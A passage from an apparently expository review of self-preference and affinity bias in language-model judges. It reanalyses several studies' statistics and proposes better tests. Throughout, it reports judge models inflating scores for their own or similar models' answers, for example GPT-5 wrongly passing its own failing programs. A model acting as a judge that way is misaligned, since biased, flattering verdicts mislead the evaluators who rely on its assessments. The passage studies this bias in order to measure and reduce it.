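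Kim and colleagues' test shows how much damage shared errors can do if a judge relies entirely on its own answers, but it can't show how much real judges rely on theirs.

### An experiment with real judges

Goel and colleagues tested language-model judges on 8,707 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, keeping only those that a model could answer without seeing the options. They used Qwen2.5-32B to select the questions and later used it as one of the judges. That isn't ideal, but it is unlikely to explain results that also appear with judges from other companies.

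They used 39 candidates from six model families, ranging from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. Each candidate answered every question in two formats:

- In multiple choice, it saw the options and answered without writing out any reasoning. These answers came from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and the researchers used them to calculate accuracy and CAPA.
- In free response, it saw no options and reasoned step by step before answering. A program then extracted the final answer for the judges.

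Nine judges, all open-weight models trained to follow instructions, marked the free responses right or wrong. Their prompts included neither the options nor a reference answer. No judge marked its own answers, so self-preference can't affect the results.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate in multiple choice, at 51% against 41%.

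Across all candidates, every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. The main text gives an average correlation of 0.84, but an appendix comparing CAPA with error consistency gives 0.90 for CAPA and 0.85 for error consistency. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy between 0.84 and 0.90. The correlations calculated from its regression tables average about 0.90 across judges, so that figure is probably the right one for the final data.

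Neither figure is strong evidence of bias, because both could reflect the candidates' accuracy. The same tables imply that judge scores correlate at about 0.93 with the candidates' multiple-choice accuracy, which is higher than either figure. More accurate candidates also tend to resemble the judges more, since CAPA and accuracy correlate at about 0.85 in these data.

### The results after controlling for accuracy

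Goel and colleagues therefore removed the effect of accuracy in two ways. A *partial correlation* correlates the parts of the judge score and of similarity that accuracy doesn't predict. A *multiple regression* fits the judge score as a constant plus similarity and accuracy, each multiplied by its own coefficient.

| Judge | Partial correlation (95% interval) | Similarity coefficient | Accuracy coefficient |
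|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 (0.34–0.77) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 (0.13–0.66) | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 (0.12–0.66) | 0.47 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 (0.42–0.81) | 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 (0.14–0.67) | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 (0.03–0.60) | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 (0.41–0.80) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 (0.41–0.80) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
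| Ministral 8B | 0.60 (0.34–0.77) | 0.82 | 0.43 |

All the partial correlations and coefficients are statistically significant. At equal multiple-choice accuracy, a candidate whose CAPA with the judge is 0.1 higher gets a judge score about 4 to 11 points higher. (The appendix's text gives 0.35 as the lowest similarity coefficient, but that is the lowest partial correlation. The lowest coefficient is 0.41.)

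Ministral gave higher scores to similar models. Family preference can't explain this, because Ministral's developer, Mistral, made none of the 39 candidates.

Goel and colleagues point out that accuracy affects scores more with the more capable judges, while similarity affects them more with the smaller ones. A judge that simply marked an answer right whenever it matched its own would show both patterns. For example, suppose the questions have ten options and the candidate is 40% accurate, with errors independent of the judge's. If the judge's accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the gain in judge score from one more point of candidate accuracy doubles from 0.33 to 0.67 points, and the effect of similarity falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The coefficients in the table are similar in size, although they come from a different format and a version of CAPA that uses probabilities.

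But the judges weren't simply matching answers. The regression constant for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.33, so this judge would accept about a third of the answers even from a candidate with no accuracy and no similarity to it, while a judge that strictly matched answers would accept hardly any. Llama 3.1 8B also has the largest similarity coefficient, but its residuals and Ministral's failed a test of normality, so the intervals for these two judges are less trustworthy.

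### Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control

The judges marked free responses, but the regression controlled for quality using multiple-choice accuracy. If some candidates are better at free response than their multiple-choice accuracy suggests, they deserve higher judge scores than the regression predicts. If they are also more similar to the judges, the extra marks will look like an effect of similarity.

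Goel and colleagues' appendix shows that this is a real possibility. Most candidates did about 5–10% worse in free response than in multiple choice, but the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in free response. These models make up 10 of the 39 candidates, and five of the nine judges come from the same two families. Qwen2.5-7B is one of those 10 candidates, so its true deficit in the example with Llama 3.1 70B was probably smaller than the 10 points measured in multiple choice.

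The problem also affects judges from other families. All nine judges were instruction-trained, which tends to make models overconfident, and confidence alone raises CAPA. An instruction-trained candidate will therefore tend to have a higher CAPA with every judge than its base version. For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the instruction-trained version was also the one that did unusually well in free response. The raw correlation with error consistency, which ignores confidence, was nearly as high as with CAPA, but the researchers report partial correlations only for CAPA.

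The regression tables allow a rough estimate of how good the control would need to be. For Qwen2.5-32B as judge, they imply these correlations:

| | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Judge score and similarity | 0.90 |
| Judge score and multiple-choice accuracy | 0.94 |
| Similarity and multiple-choice accuracy | 0.88 |

Suppose this judge has no bias, and judge score, multiple-choice accuracy and similarity are linked only through each candidate's true quality in free response. The correlations in the table would still arise if true quality correlated at 0.98 with judge score, 0.96 with multiple-choice accuracy and 0.91 with similarity. Each entry is roughly the product of two of these numbers, such as 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.94. An unbiased judge could therefore produce the partial correlation of 0.43, even if multiple-choice accuracy correlated with true quality at 0.96.

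The same explanation works for the other Qwen and Llama judges. It narrowly fails for the two Gemma judges and Ministral, because their scores would need a correlation with true quality slightly above 1, which is impossible. With 38 or 39 candidates, that failure could be due to chance. For the other six judges, the explanation requires scores that correlate almost perfectly with true quality, at 0.97 to 0.99. The experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, but it is not the most likely one for all nine results.

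### The better control that went unused

Goel and colleagues also measured free-response quality more directly. They showed five of the judges the answer options and which one was correct, had them mark every free response again, and took the majority verdict. They consider these verdicts a good proxy for real correctness.

They used the panel to check that free-response and multiple-choice results broadly agree, and to see how well each judge ranked the candidates. But the partial correlations and regressions all use multiple-choice accuracy. Repeating them with the panel's verdicts would directly test whether unmeasured quality explains the effect. All five panel members were also judges in the main experiment. This is a weakness, but a judge given the right answer has much less need to rely on its own.

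Most judges on the panel ranked the candidates fairly well but accepted too many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted too many even from weak candidates. Qwen2.5-72B was good at catching weak candidates' errors but became too lenient as the candidates got stronger. Goel and colleagues attribute this to affinity bias, since the stronger candidates are also more similar to Qwen2.5-72B. A simpler explanation is that strong candidates make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where any judge is less likely to know the answer.

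### Thirty-nine candidates are fewer than they seem

The intervals in the table assume that every candidate is an independent data point. However, 14 of the 39 are Qwen2.5 models, and most of the 39 belong to pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version. If a judge scores one member of a family too highly, it will probably do the same for the others, for the same reason.

The conclusion depends on the number of independent data points, which is unknown. If the candidates carried as much information as 15 independent ones, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. Five of the nine judges would meet that threshold, but the four with 32 billion parameters or more would not. Those four are the strongest judges and the ones evaluators would be most likely to choose. The nine results are also not separate confirmations, because the judges marked the same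 answers to the same questions.

A simple check would be to leave out one family of candidates at a time and see whether the effect remains. Another would be to compare candidates only within a family, for example by testing whether a judge overrates the Qwen models most similar to it.

Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they describe as an open problem. Their experiment makes it plausible that similarity affects the scores from all nine judges, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

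### A test on separate questions

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a replication. It compared 18 models from six families, including recent commercial ones, and used GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. Goel and colleagues had measured similarity and judge scores on the same questions, whereas Kuai and colleagues measured similarity on 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro and tested the judges on 1,000 law and business questions. They then repeated the judging on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without answer options, using the 14 models still available.

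The study introduces two measures of similarity, both adjusted for question difficulty. The first measures how much more often two models both answer a question wrong than its difficulty predicts, with more weight on easy questions. It estimates difficulty from the failures of the other 16 models. The second measures how much more often two models choose the same wrong option than that option's popularity among the other models predicts.

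For each candidate, they calculated the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that really are right. Low precision for one candidate compared with the judge's average suggests that the judge accepts too many of that candidate's mistakes. The rank correlations between similarity and this shortfall were:

| Measure of similarity | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess joint failures | 0.51 | 0.44 |
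| Excess shared wrong options | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Plain correlation of errors | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | −0.11 | −0.17 |

Only the first two rows are statistically significant. Similarity measured on biology and psychology questions predicts judging errors in mathematics, which suggests a lasting similarity between the models beyond the particular questions they both got wrong.

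A judge's precision, the share of the answers it accepts that are right, depends on how accurate the candidate is, even if the judge treats every candidate alike. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones from every candidate. Its precision is 98% for a candidate that is right 90% of the time, and 82% for one that is right half the time. The lower precision makes the judge seem biased in favor of the weaker candidate, though it isn't.

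The two successful measures may depend on accuracy too. Both add up excess failures over the whole test, so a pair of models that often fails can reach a higher score. The plain correlation and the rate of agreement when both models are wrong don't grow with the number of failures, and neither predicted the shortfall. Candidate accuracy could therefore explain at least part of the result, and the reported correlations don't control for it.

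The result for joint failures also depends on how much extra weight the measure gives easy questions. The correlation on MATH-500 falls from 0.44 to 0.03 with no extra weight, and to 0.28 or less with a heavier weight. The measure of shared wrong options doesn't use this weight.

The sample is also small. The p-values correspond to about 34 judge–candidate pairs on MMLU-Pro, though pairing three judges with 17 other models each would give 51. With 34 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7. Kuai and colleagues make no causal claim.

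### Measuring the wrong answers that judges accept

A judge's treatment of right and wrong answers is clearer if the evaluator keeps the two apart. For any judge, whether or not it matches answers against its own:

judge score = accuracy × share of right answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured these shares directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. In their main comparison, 21 models that had been trained further after the base stage marked one another's solutions on nine tests, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each judge reasoned step by step, then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers checked the same solutions against an answer key or the puzzle's rules, which avoids the format mismatch in Goel and colleagues' control.

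Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a system would gain by discarding solutions until the judge accepted one. The gain shrank as the solver's and judge's solutions became more similar.

These results fit the idea that judges overlook mistakes like their own, but the strength of the candidates could again explain some of the results. When a model marks its own answers, a better judge is also a better candidate, and its remaining mistakes come from harder problems. When it marks answers from other families, every judge sees nearly the same candidates, so a better judge catches their mistakes more easily. The gain from discarding solutions is also small for any strong candidate, because it can't exceed the candidate's error rate.

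Some models also check their own work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models. A second check by the same model may add little because it repeats the first.

### A test that compares answers to the same question

All of these studies compare average results across candidates, which makes it hard to separate similarity from ability. An evaluator who has reference answers can avoid much of the problem by comparing individual answers to the same question:

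1. Have the judge answer every question itself, in the same format as the candidates.
2. In a separate session, have it mark the candidates' answers without the reference.
3. Use the reference to find the wrong answers, and sort them by whether they match the judge's own answer.
4. For each question that has both kinds, compare how often the judge accepts them.

Both groups contain only wrong answers to the same questions, so neither the candidates' accuracy nor the difficulty of the questions can explain a gap. A wrong answer that matches the judge's own might still seem more plausible than the others to any judge. Marking the same answers with a second judge that gave a different answer to the question would help rule this out.

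Most of this test could be run on Goel and colleagues' data, without new answers from any model. Eight of their nine judges were also candidates, so their free responses to the same questions already exist. Someone would still need to decide which free responses give the same answer.

To compare two candidates instead, the evaluator needs enough wrong answers from each. In the example with S as judge, S accepted 9 of T's 40 wrong answers and about 3 of the independent model's 40. This difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 75 wrong answers from each candidate. That means roughly 190 questions if both candidates are 60% accurate, or 750 if both are 90% accurate.

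## Separating favouritism from quality when judges compare or score answers

A judge that rates its own essay above another is biased only if its essay isn't better, and essays have no answer key to check that against. An evaluator therefore needs a stand-in for an answer's true quality, such as other judges' ratings or a human score. The choice of stand-in affects the size of the measured bias and sometimes its direction.

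### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Awuni and colleagues used other judges as the stand-in. Four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) each supplied one candidate and one judge. Every judge compared all six pairs of candidates on each of 194 prompts, once in each order, which gave 9,312 judgments across the four judges.

A candidate scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and 0.5 if the winner changes. A judge's *support* for a candidate is the average score it gives that candidate. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so each judge's support for the four candidates always averages 0.5.

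| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for the other families | Support from the other judges | Difference between candidates | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

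To separate favouritism from answer quality, we can compare the scores that different judges give the same candidate. Qwen gets 0.620 from its own judge and 0.544 from the others, a difference of 0.076. Yi gets 0.497 and 0.421, also a difference of 0.076, so the two judges are equally biased. Comparing the scores that one judge gives different candidates hides this. The Qwen judge prefers Qwen to the other candidates by 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160, while the Yi judge shows no preference for Yi, but these results also reflect the quality of the answers, since the other three judges score Qwen's highly and Yi's poorly too.

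A judge's support for a candidate can be written as 0.5 + b + γ, where b is how far the judges' average support for that candidate is above 0.5, and γ is how far this judge's support is above that average. The four values of b sum to zero, so if Qwen's is b, the other three average −b/3. Comparing candidates therefore gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which includes Qwen's general quality. Comparing judges removes b and gives 4/3 × γ.

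Averaged over the four families, both methods give a lift of 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), because the values of b cancel out. The obvious method therefore estimates the overall bias correctly but assigns it to the wrong judges. Eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard are smaller than 6.7 percentage points, although a leaderboard win rate is a different quantity.

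The lift slightly overstates a judge's bias relative to a neutral judge, because it compares a judge that favours the candidate with three judges that favour its rivals. If all four judges favour their own families equally, each gives its own family about 5 points more than a neutral judge would and every other family about 1.7 points less.

### What the human check can and can't rule out

Comparing judges works only if the other judges' average is fair. If a Qwen judge is better than the others at recognising a good Qwen answer, perhaps because it can follow the reasoning more easily, its higher scores would look the same as favouritism.

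Awuni and colleagues collected human verdicts on 400 comparisons, with the models' names hidden. They dropped one of their three annotators under rules they had set in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 comparisons. All four judges gave usable verdicts on 248 of these, which the researchers used in a regression to estimate the effect of a judge sharing a family with a model it was judging. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. They conclude that quality as humans see it doesn't explain the effect.

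But the design of the experiment guarantees this result. All four judges saw each comparison, so the human verdict is the same for the judge from the candidate's family as for the other three, and it can't correlate with family membership. Adding it to an ordinary linear regression wouldn't have changed the coefficient, and adding a useful predictor to the logistic regression used here tends to raise the coefficient slightly. The same applies to the controls for the candidates' general strength and answer length.

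A more informative check would count how often humans agree with each side when a candidate's own judge disagrees with the other judges. If humans agreed with the Qwen judge more often than with the others, its apparent bias would be expertise. The existing annotations would be enough for a first attempt, but the two annotators agree on only two-thirds of comparisons, so their verdicts can't settle close cases.

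The effect is fairly stable. It was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231, but removing the Qwen judge lowered it to 0.037. Repeating part of the experiment with each family's smaller model as judge gave 0.066, though that result may include some self-preference. The large judges never judged their own text, so the small models presumably wrote the answers and would have been judging their own answers in the repeat.

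### Verdicts that depend on the order

The judges changed their verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places. The Qwen judge did so least often, at 42.1%, and the Gemma judge most often, at 78.8%.

Ordinary indecision can't make a judge contradict itself as often as Gemma does. Suppose a judge slightly prefers one answer and picks it with probability p, whatever the order. Its verdicts in the two orders contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. If a judge instead picks the first answer with probability q regardless of content, that probability is q² + (1 − q)², which can reach 1. Gemma's rate fits a q of about 0.88.

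Running both orders stops this habit from helping any candidate, but it also hides favouritism. A judge that almost always picks the first answer will pick Qwen when Qwen comes first and its rival when the rival does. The pair then scores 0.5, even if the judge would have chosen Qwen on content alone. Gemma was consistent on about 21% of pairs, and only those pairs can move its support for its own family away from 0.5. To reach the overall 0.543, Gemma's candidate must have won roughly 70% of them.

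When Awuni and colleagues kept only the consistent pairs, the average lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211. They warn against treating 0.211 as the corrected value, because whether a pair is consistent depends on the judges' verdicts, and the Qwen judge contributes far more consistent pairs than the Gemma judge. A judge without position bias would probably show a lift above 0.067, but we can't tell from this experiment how much higher it would be.

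### Adjusting for human scores

If judges score each answer separately, there is no order to worry about. Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected such scores and used human ratings as the stand-in for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The same nine models then judged the answers by the same rules. The researchers fitted this regression:

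judge's score = constant + δ + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model) + error

Here δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones, γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. The full version also allows for differences between the six qualities. In one of the paper's simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If humans score two answers at 0.5, the judge would then give 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the one it didn't.

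The terms δ and β improve on checking whether a judge scores its own answers higher than humans do, because a lenient judge scores all answers higher than humans do without favouring its own.

GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. The effects were small, but most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of 0.02 could determine whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

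The method assumes that, apart from favouritism, judges and humans rate answers by the same standards. If judges rate long answers higher than humans do, a judge that writes long answers will seem to favour itself. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates here, but the same problem could arise with tone or formatting.

Noise in the human scores is harder to deal with. Like controlling for multiple-choice accuracy in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, controlling for a noisy score removes only part of the real difference in quality, and γ absorbs the rest. Suppose a judge's own answers are better than the others by 0.05, the judge scores perfectly, and 60% of the variation in the human scores is real and 40% is noise. The regression will then estimate a self-preference of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, about as large as the effects in the study. A judge with weaker answers than the others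 would get a negative γ for the same reason.

Some results fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the strongest models, had clearly positive estimates, and the weak Llama 3 8B had a negative one. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, another weak model, also favoured itself. Llama 3 8B was harshest on its own answers when judging faithfulness, where humans saw almost no difference between the models, so noise could have hidden little real difference. Replacing the human scores with the average score from judges in other model families gave similar results. Noise may inflate some of these estimates, but it is unlikely to explain them all.

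### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics or programming, a program can check which of two answers is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders. The questions came from MATH500, MMLU and the programming test MBPP+. They measured bias only on questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

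Self-preference is *legitimate* when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right, and *harmful* when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged answers on MATH500, nearly 97% of its votes for its own answers were legitimate. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can hold because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge and its opponent answer 1,000 questions, exactly one of them is right on each, and the judge is right on 960. The judge correctly picks its own answer on 940 of those 960 and wrongly picks it on 34 of the other 40. Then 940 of its 974 votes for itself are legitimate, or 97%, even though it has caught only 6 of its 40 mistakes. That share depends as much on the opponents as on the judge, and most of the seven opponents were small or old models.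 Against equally strong opponents, the judge would be wrong in more of the comparisons where only one answer is right, and the share would fall.

Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models are better judges overall but tend to be worse at rejecting their own mistakes, most clearly on MATH500 and MMLU. This looks like overconfidence that grows with ability, though on the hard questions a strong model gets wrong, it might accept other models' wrong answers too.

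### Giving the judge someone else's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They take a question where the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for that one. The difference between the two probabilities is the part of the preference that depends on the judge having written the answer.

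They applied this baseline to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 queries in all. Of the earlier findings of self-preference, 51% remained statistically significant. These are some of the individual results:

| Judge | Test | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers, in points | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
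| Llama 3.2 3B | MATH500 | 30.6% | −5.1 | 144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 | 59 |

The baseline changes which judges look biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own worse answers less often than most of the 11 judges, but it had the largest excess over the baseline because it voted for other models' worse answers even less often.

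The result reverses on the news summary tasks from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, one of the best-known reports of self-preference. With the baseline, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points *less* likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. But summaries have no answer key, so another model, GPT-5.2, labelled which ones were worse. Its labels also show only that both summaries were worse than the reference model's, not by how much.

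Roytburg and colleagues report that the baseline removes 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. That figure is easy to misread because a judge that can't tell two answers apart will vote for its own about half the time, which isn't a 50-point bias. Suppose a judge votes for its own worse answers 55% of the time and for other models' worse answers 45% of the time. Its real preference is 10 points, but the baseline removes 45 of the original 55 points, or 82%. The average also includes judges that vote for their own worse answers less often than for other models', and each of these counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

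A different weakness of counting significant findings is that strong models make few mistakes, which leaves few questions on which to test them. Qwen2.5 7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500 but narrowly missed significance with 29 questions. A non-significant result on so few questions is weak evidence that a judge is fair. When strong judges do show an excess, it is often large, so the link between ability and self-preference that Chen and colleagues reported seems to partly hold.

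Subtracting the baseline isolates the effect of authorship, which may be narrower than what an evaluator wants to measure. The substitute answers come from other models, some of them similar to the judge. If the judge accepts their mistakes because it would have made them too, subtracting the baseline removes that error as if it were ordinary poor judging. An evaluator who has already excluded the judge from the ranking should worry more about that error than about the effect of authorship.

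As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, which suggests that the remaining excess comes from something in the text other than its conclusion. A direct test for affinity bias would compare the judge's votes for these substitutes with its votes for substitutes that made different mistakes.

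The two groups disagree about whether reasoning reduces favouritism. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. Using the new baseline, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results for step-by-step reasoning, with the excess rising for Qwen judges and on MMLU. Reasoning may make judges more accurate without making them fairer to other models.

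### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall mark with a list of specific criteria, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to see a doctor. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. These narrower judgements ought to leave less room for favouritism.

Judges that score with rubrics can still show favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much judges overestimate answers on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. Gemma judges tended to overestimate other Gemma models, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma overestimated itself by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are the easiest to verify. To reduce favouritism, evaluators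 could therefore write criteria that the judge can check against the text, though this won't be possible for every quality that matters.

### Judges that are neutral or harsh on their own kind

Several of these results, from more than one method, show no bias or a negative one. Llama judges had the smallest lift in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, and they showed no family preference in the regression on human scores or on HealthBench. But Gemma judges stood out both on HealthBench and among the four families.

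Qwen judges are less consistent in favouring their own family. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to compare feedback written by smaller models from the same three families. To check for bias, they compared the win rates that different judges gave the same family, much as Awuni and colleagues did. Compared with the other judges, the Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher, the Llama judge 2.6 points higher, and the Qwen judge 2.8 points lower.

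In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge gave its own family 7.6 points *more*. The model generations are the same, so the difference probably comes from the task or the candidates. Many of the candidates that wrote the story feedback had extra training to make their feedback more useful, which may have made them less like the larger models in their families. These three figures have no confidence intervals, so the negative one could also be noise.

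Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, looked at a broader kind of similarity, in how models generate text. Most language models are *autoregressive*, writing one fragment of text after another. *Diffusion* models fill in many positions at once and refine them over several steps. Three judges of each type answered 150 prompts and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers used Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression, but replaced the human score with the average score from the other five judges.

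Five of the six judges favoured their own answers, four of them significantly, and the estimate for all six together was 0.38 points. This estimate is probably a little high, because when a judge scores another model's answer, its score is compared with five others, and one of those is that model's inflated score for its own answer. This makes the judge seem to undervalue other models' answers slightly. If all the judges favour themselves equally, the true figure is about 0.32.

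Two judges marked down other models of their own type. After accounting for quality, DiffusionGemma scored other diffusion models 0.46 points lower relative to autoregressive ones, and the autoregressive Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own type down by 0.21 points. The estimate across all six judges was close to zero, at −0.07.

DiffusionGemma's result may be partly family preference. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, one of the three autoregressive candidates. If DiffusionGemma gave Gemma 4 the same 0.54-point bonus that it gave itself, the autoregressive average would rise by 0.18, which would account for over a third of the 0.46. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no close relative among the diffusion models, so its result needs another explanation.

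A judge's bias can also vary a lot with the subject. Casu and colleagues found almost no self-preference in Claude Haiku 4.5, but they note that in the rubric study it strongly favoured its own programming answers and was harsher on its own medical ones. A judge's bias on one kind of task may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on another.

### Where family and similarity come apart

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) found that some judges favoured models from other companies. They studied 12 models that can read images as well as text. Each model captioned 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions for reference and once without.

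To separate preference from quality, the researchers put the average scores in a grid and rescaled it in two steps. They first gave every judge's scores the same mean and spread, which removes differences in strictness. Then they did the same with the scores each captioning model received, which removes differences in quality. A positive number means the judge scored a model's captions higher than the other judges did, after adjusting for strictness. Its size is relative to how much the judges differ on that model.

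All 12 judges preferred their own captions, with or without the human references, but the sizes of these preferences are hard to compare. With 12 judges, no preference score can exceed about 3.3, and a small preference can come close to that if the other 11 judges give similar scores. One very low score from another judge can instead make the preference look smaller. Qwen2.5-VL's preference for itself rose from 0.49 to 0.93 when the researchers removed one judge that had scored it unusually low.

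Judges also favoured some models other than themselves. LLaVA-1.5 showed family preference in the usual sense, favouring two successors that had inherited parts of its training data or components. Four models that share a Qwen language model at their core also tended to favour one another, including Molmo, which a different organisation developed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they have no publicly known connection.

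The Llama judges may be an example of the reverse. They show little family preference in most of these studies, yet Llama 3.1 8B had the largest similarity coefficient of the nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested. Those judges marked answers right or wrong instead of comparing them, so the task may explain the contrast. Alternatively, a judge may show no preference for its own family and still mark wrong answers as right when the mistakes are like its own.

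None of these experiments measured shared mistakes alongside family membership. Awuni and colleagues included a similarity measure, which didn't predict support, but it was based on embeddings, which mostly capture topic. To find out whether shared mistakes or family membership matters more, a study would need CAPA or a comparable measure for every pair of judge and candidate. It would also need enough same-family pairs that share few mistakes, and enough cross-family pairs that share many, to separate the two effects.

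## Finding out why similar answers are favoured

A judge might favour similar answers for four main reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a reference answer should help a judge that shares a candidate's mistakes, but it may not help one that prefers familiar wording.

| Explanation | The judge favours | The bias should disappear when |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | answers with an error it would also make | the judge knows the right answer |
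| Familiar wording | text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it | the competing answers are equally predictable |
| Recognition | text it identifies as its own | the judge can't tell who wrote the text |
| Shared training data | models trained on text from it or its relatives | the candidates learned from unrelated text |

Shared training data doesn't compete with the other three, because it could be what gives two models the same mistakes or the same wording.

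### Shared mistakes

If judges favour similar models because both make the same mistakes, the bias should appear only on questions the judge would get wrong. A judge shouldn't favour even a sibling model's wrong answer unless it would make the same mistake itself.

Some of the largest effects appear in programming. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 12 judges decided whether programs would pass a series of tests, and the researchers compared the verdicts with the real results. When GPT-5's own programs failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly judged that they would pass 38% of the time. For programs from outside its family, the average was 1.9%. Strong models' bugs may be harder to spot, so the researchers also compared GPT-5's verdicts on its own programs with its verdicts on those of three other strong models, using only tests that both models' programs had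 failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program.

GPT-5 may overrate a buggy program it wrote because it misses the same bug again when reading the code, or because it recognises the code as its own and trusts it more. Giving it another model's program with the same bug would help separate the two explanations. In a similar check by Roytburg and colleagues, some judges still preferred their own version of the same wrong answer, so a shared conclusion can't explain all self-preference.

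The best evidence on why judges favour other models similar to themselves is still the correlation between similarity and judge scores. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity from multiple-choice answers, which contain none of the model's own wording. This suggests that the bias comes from shared mistakes rather than familiar wording, but the evidence is weak because models that make the same mistakes may also write alike.

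### Familiar wording

A language model can measure how predictable it finds a text that it didn't write. It reads the text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability it would have given to each token that actually comes next. The *log-probability* is the natural logarithm of that probability, and its average over all tokens is closer to zero for more predictable text. *Perplexity* expresses the same average on a different scale:

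perplexity = e^(−average log-probability)

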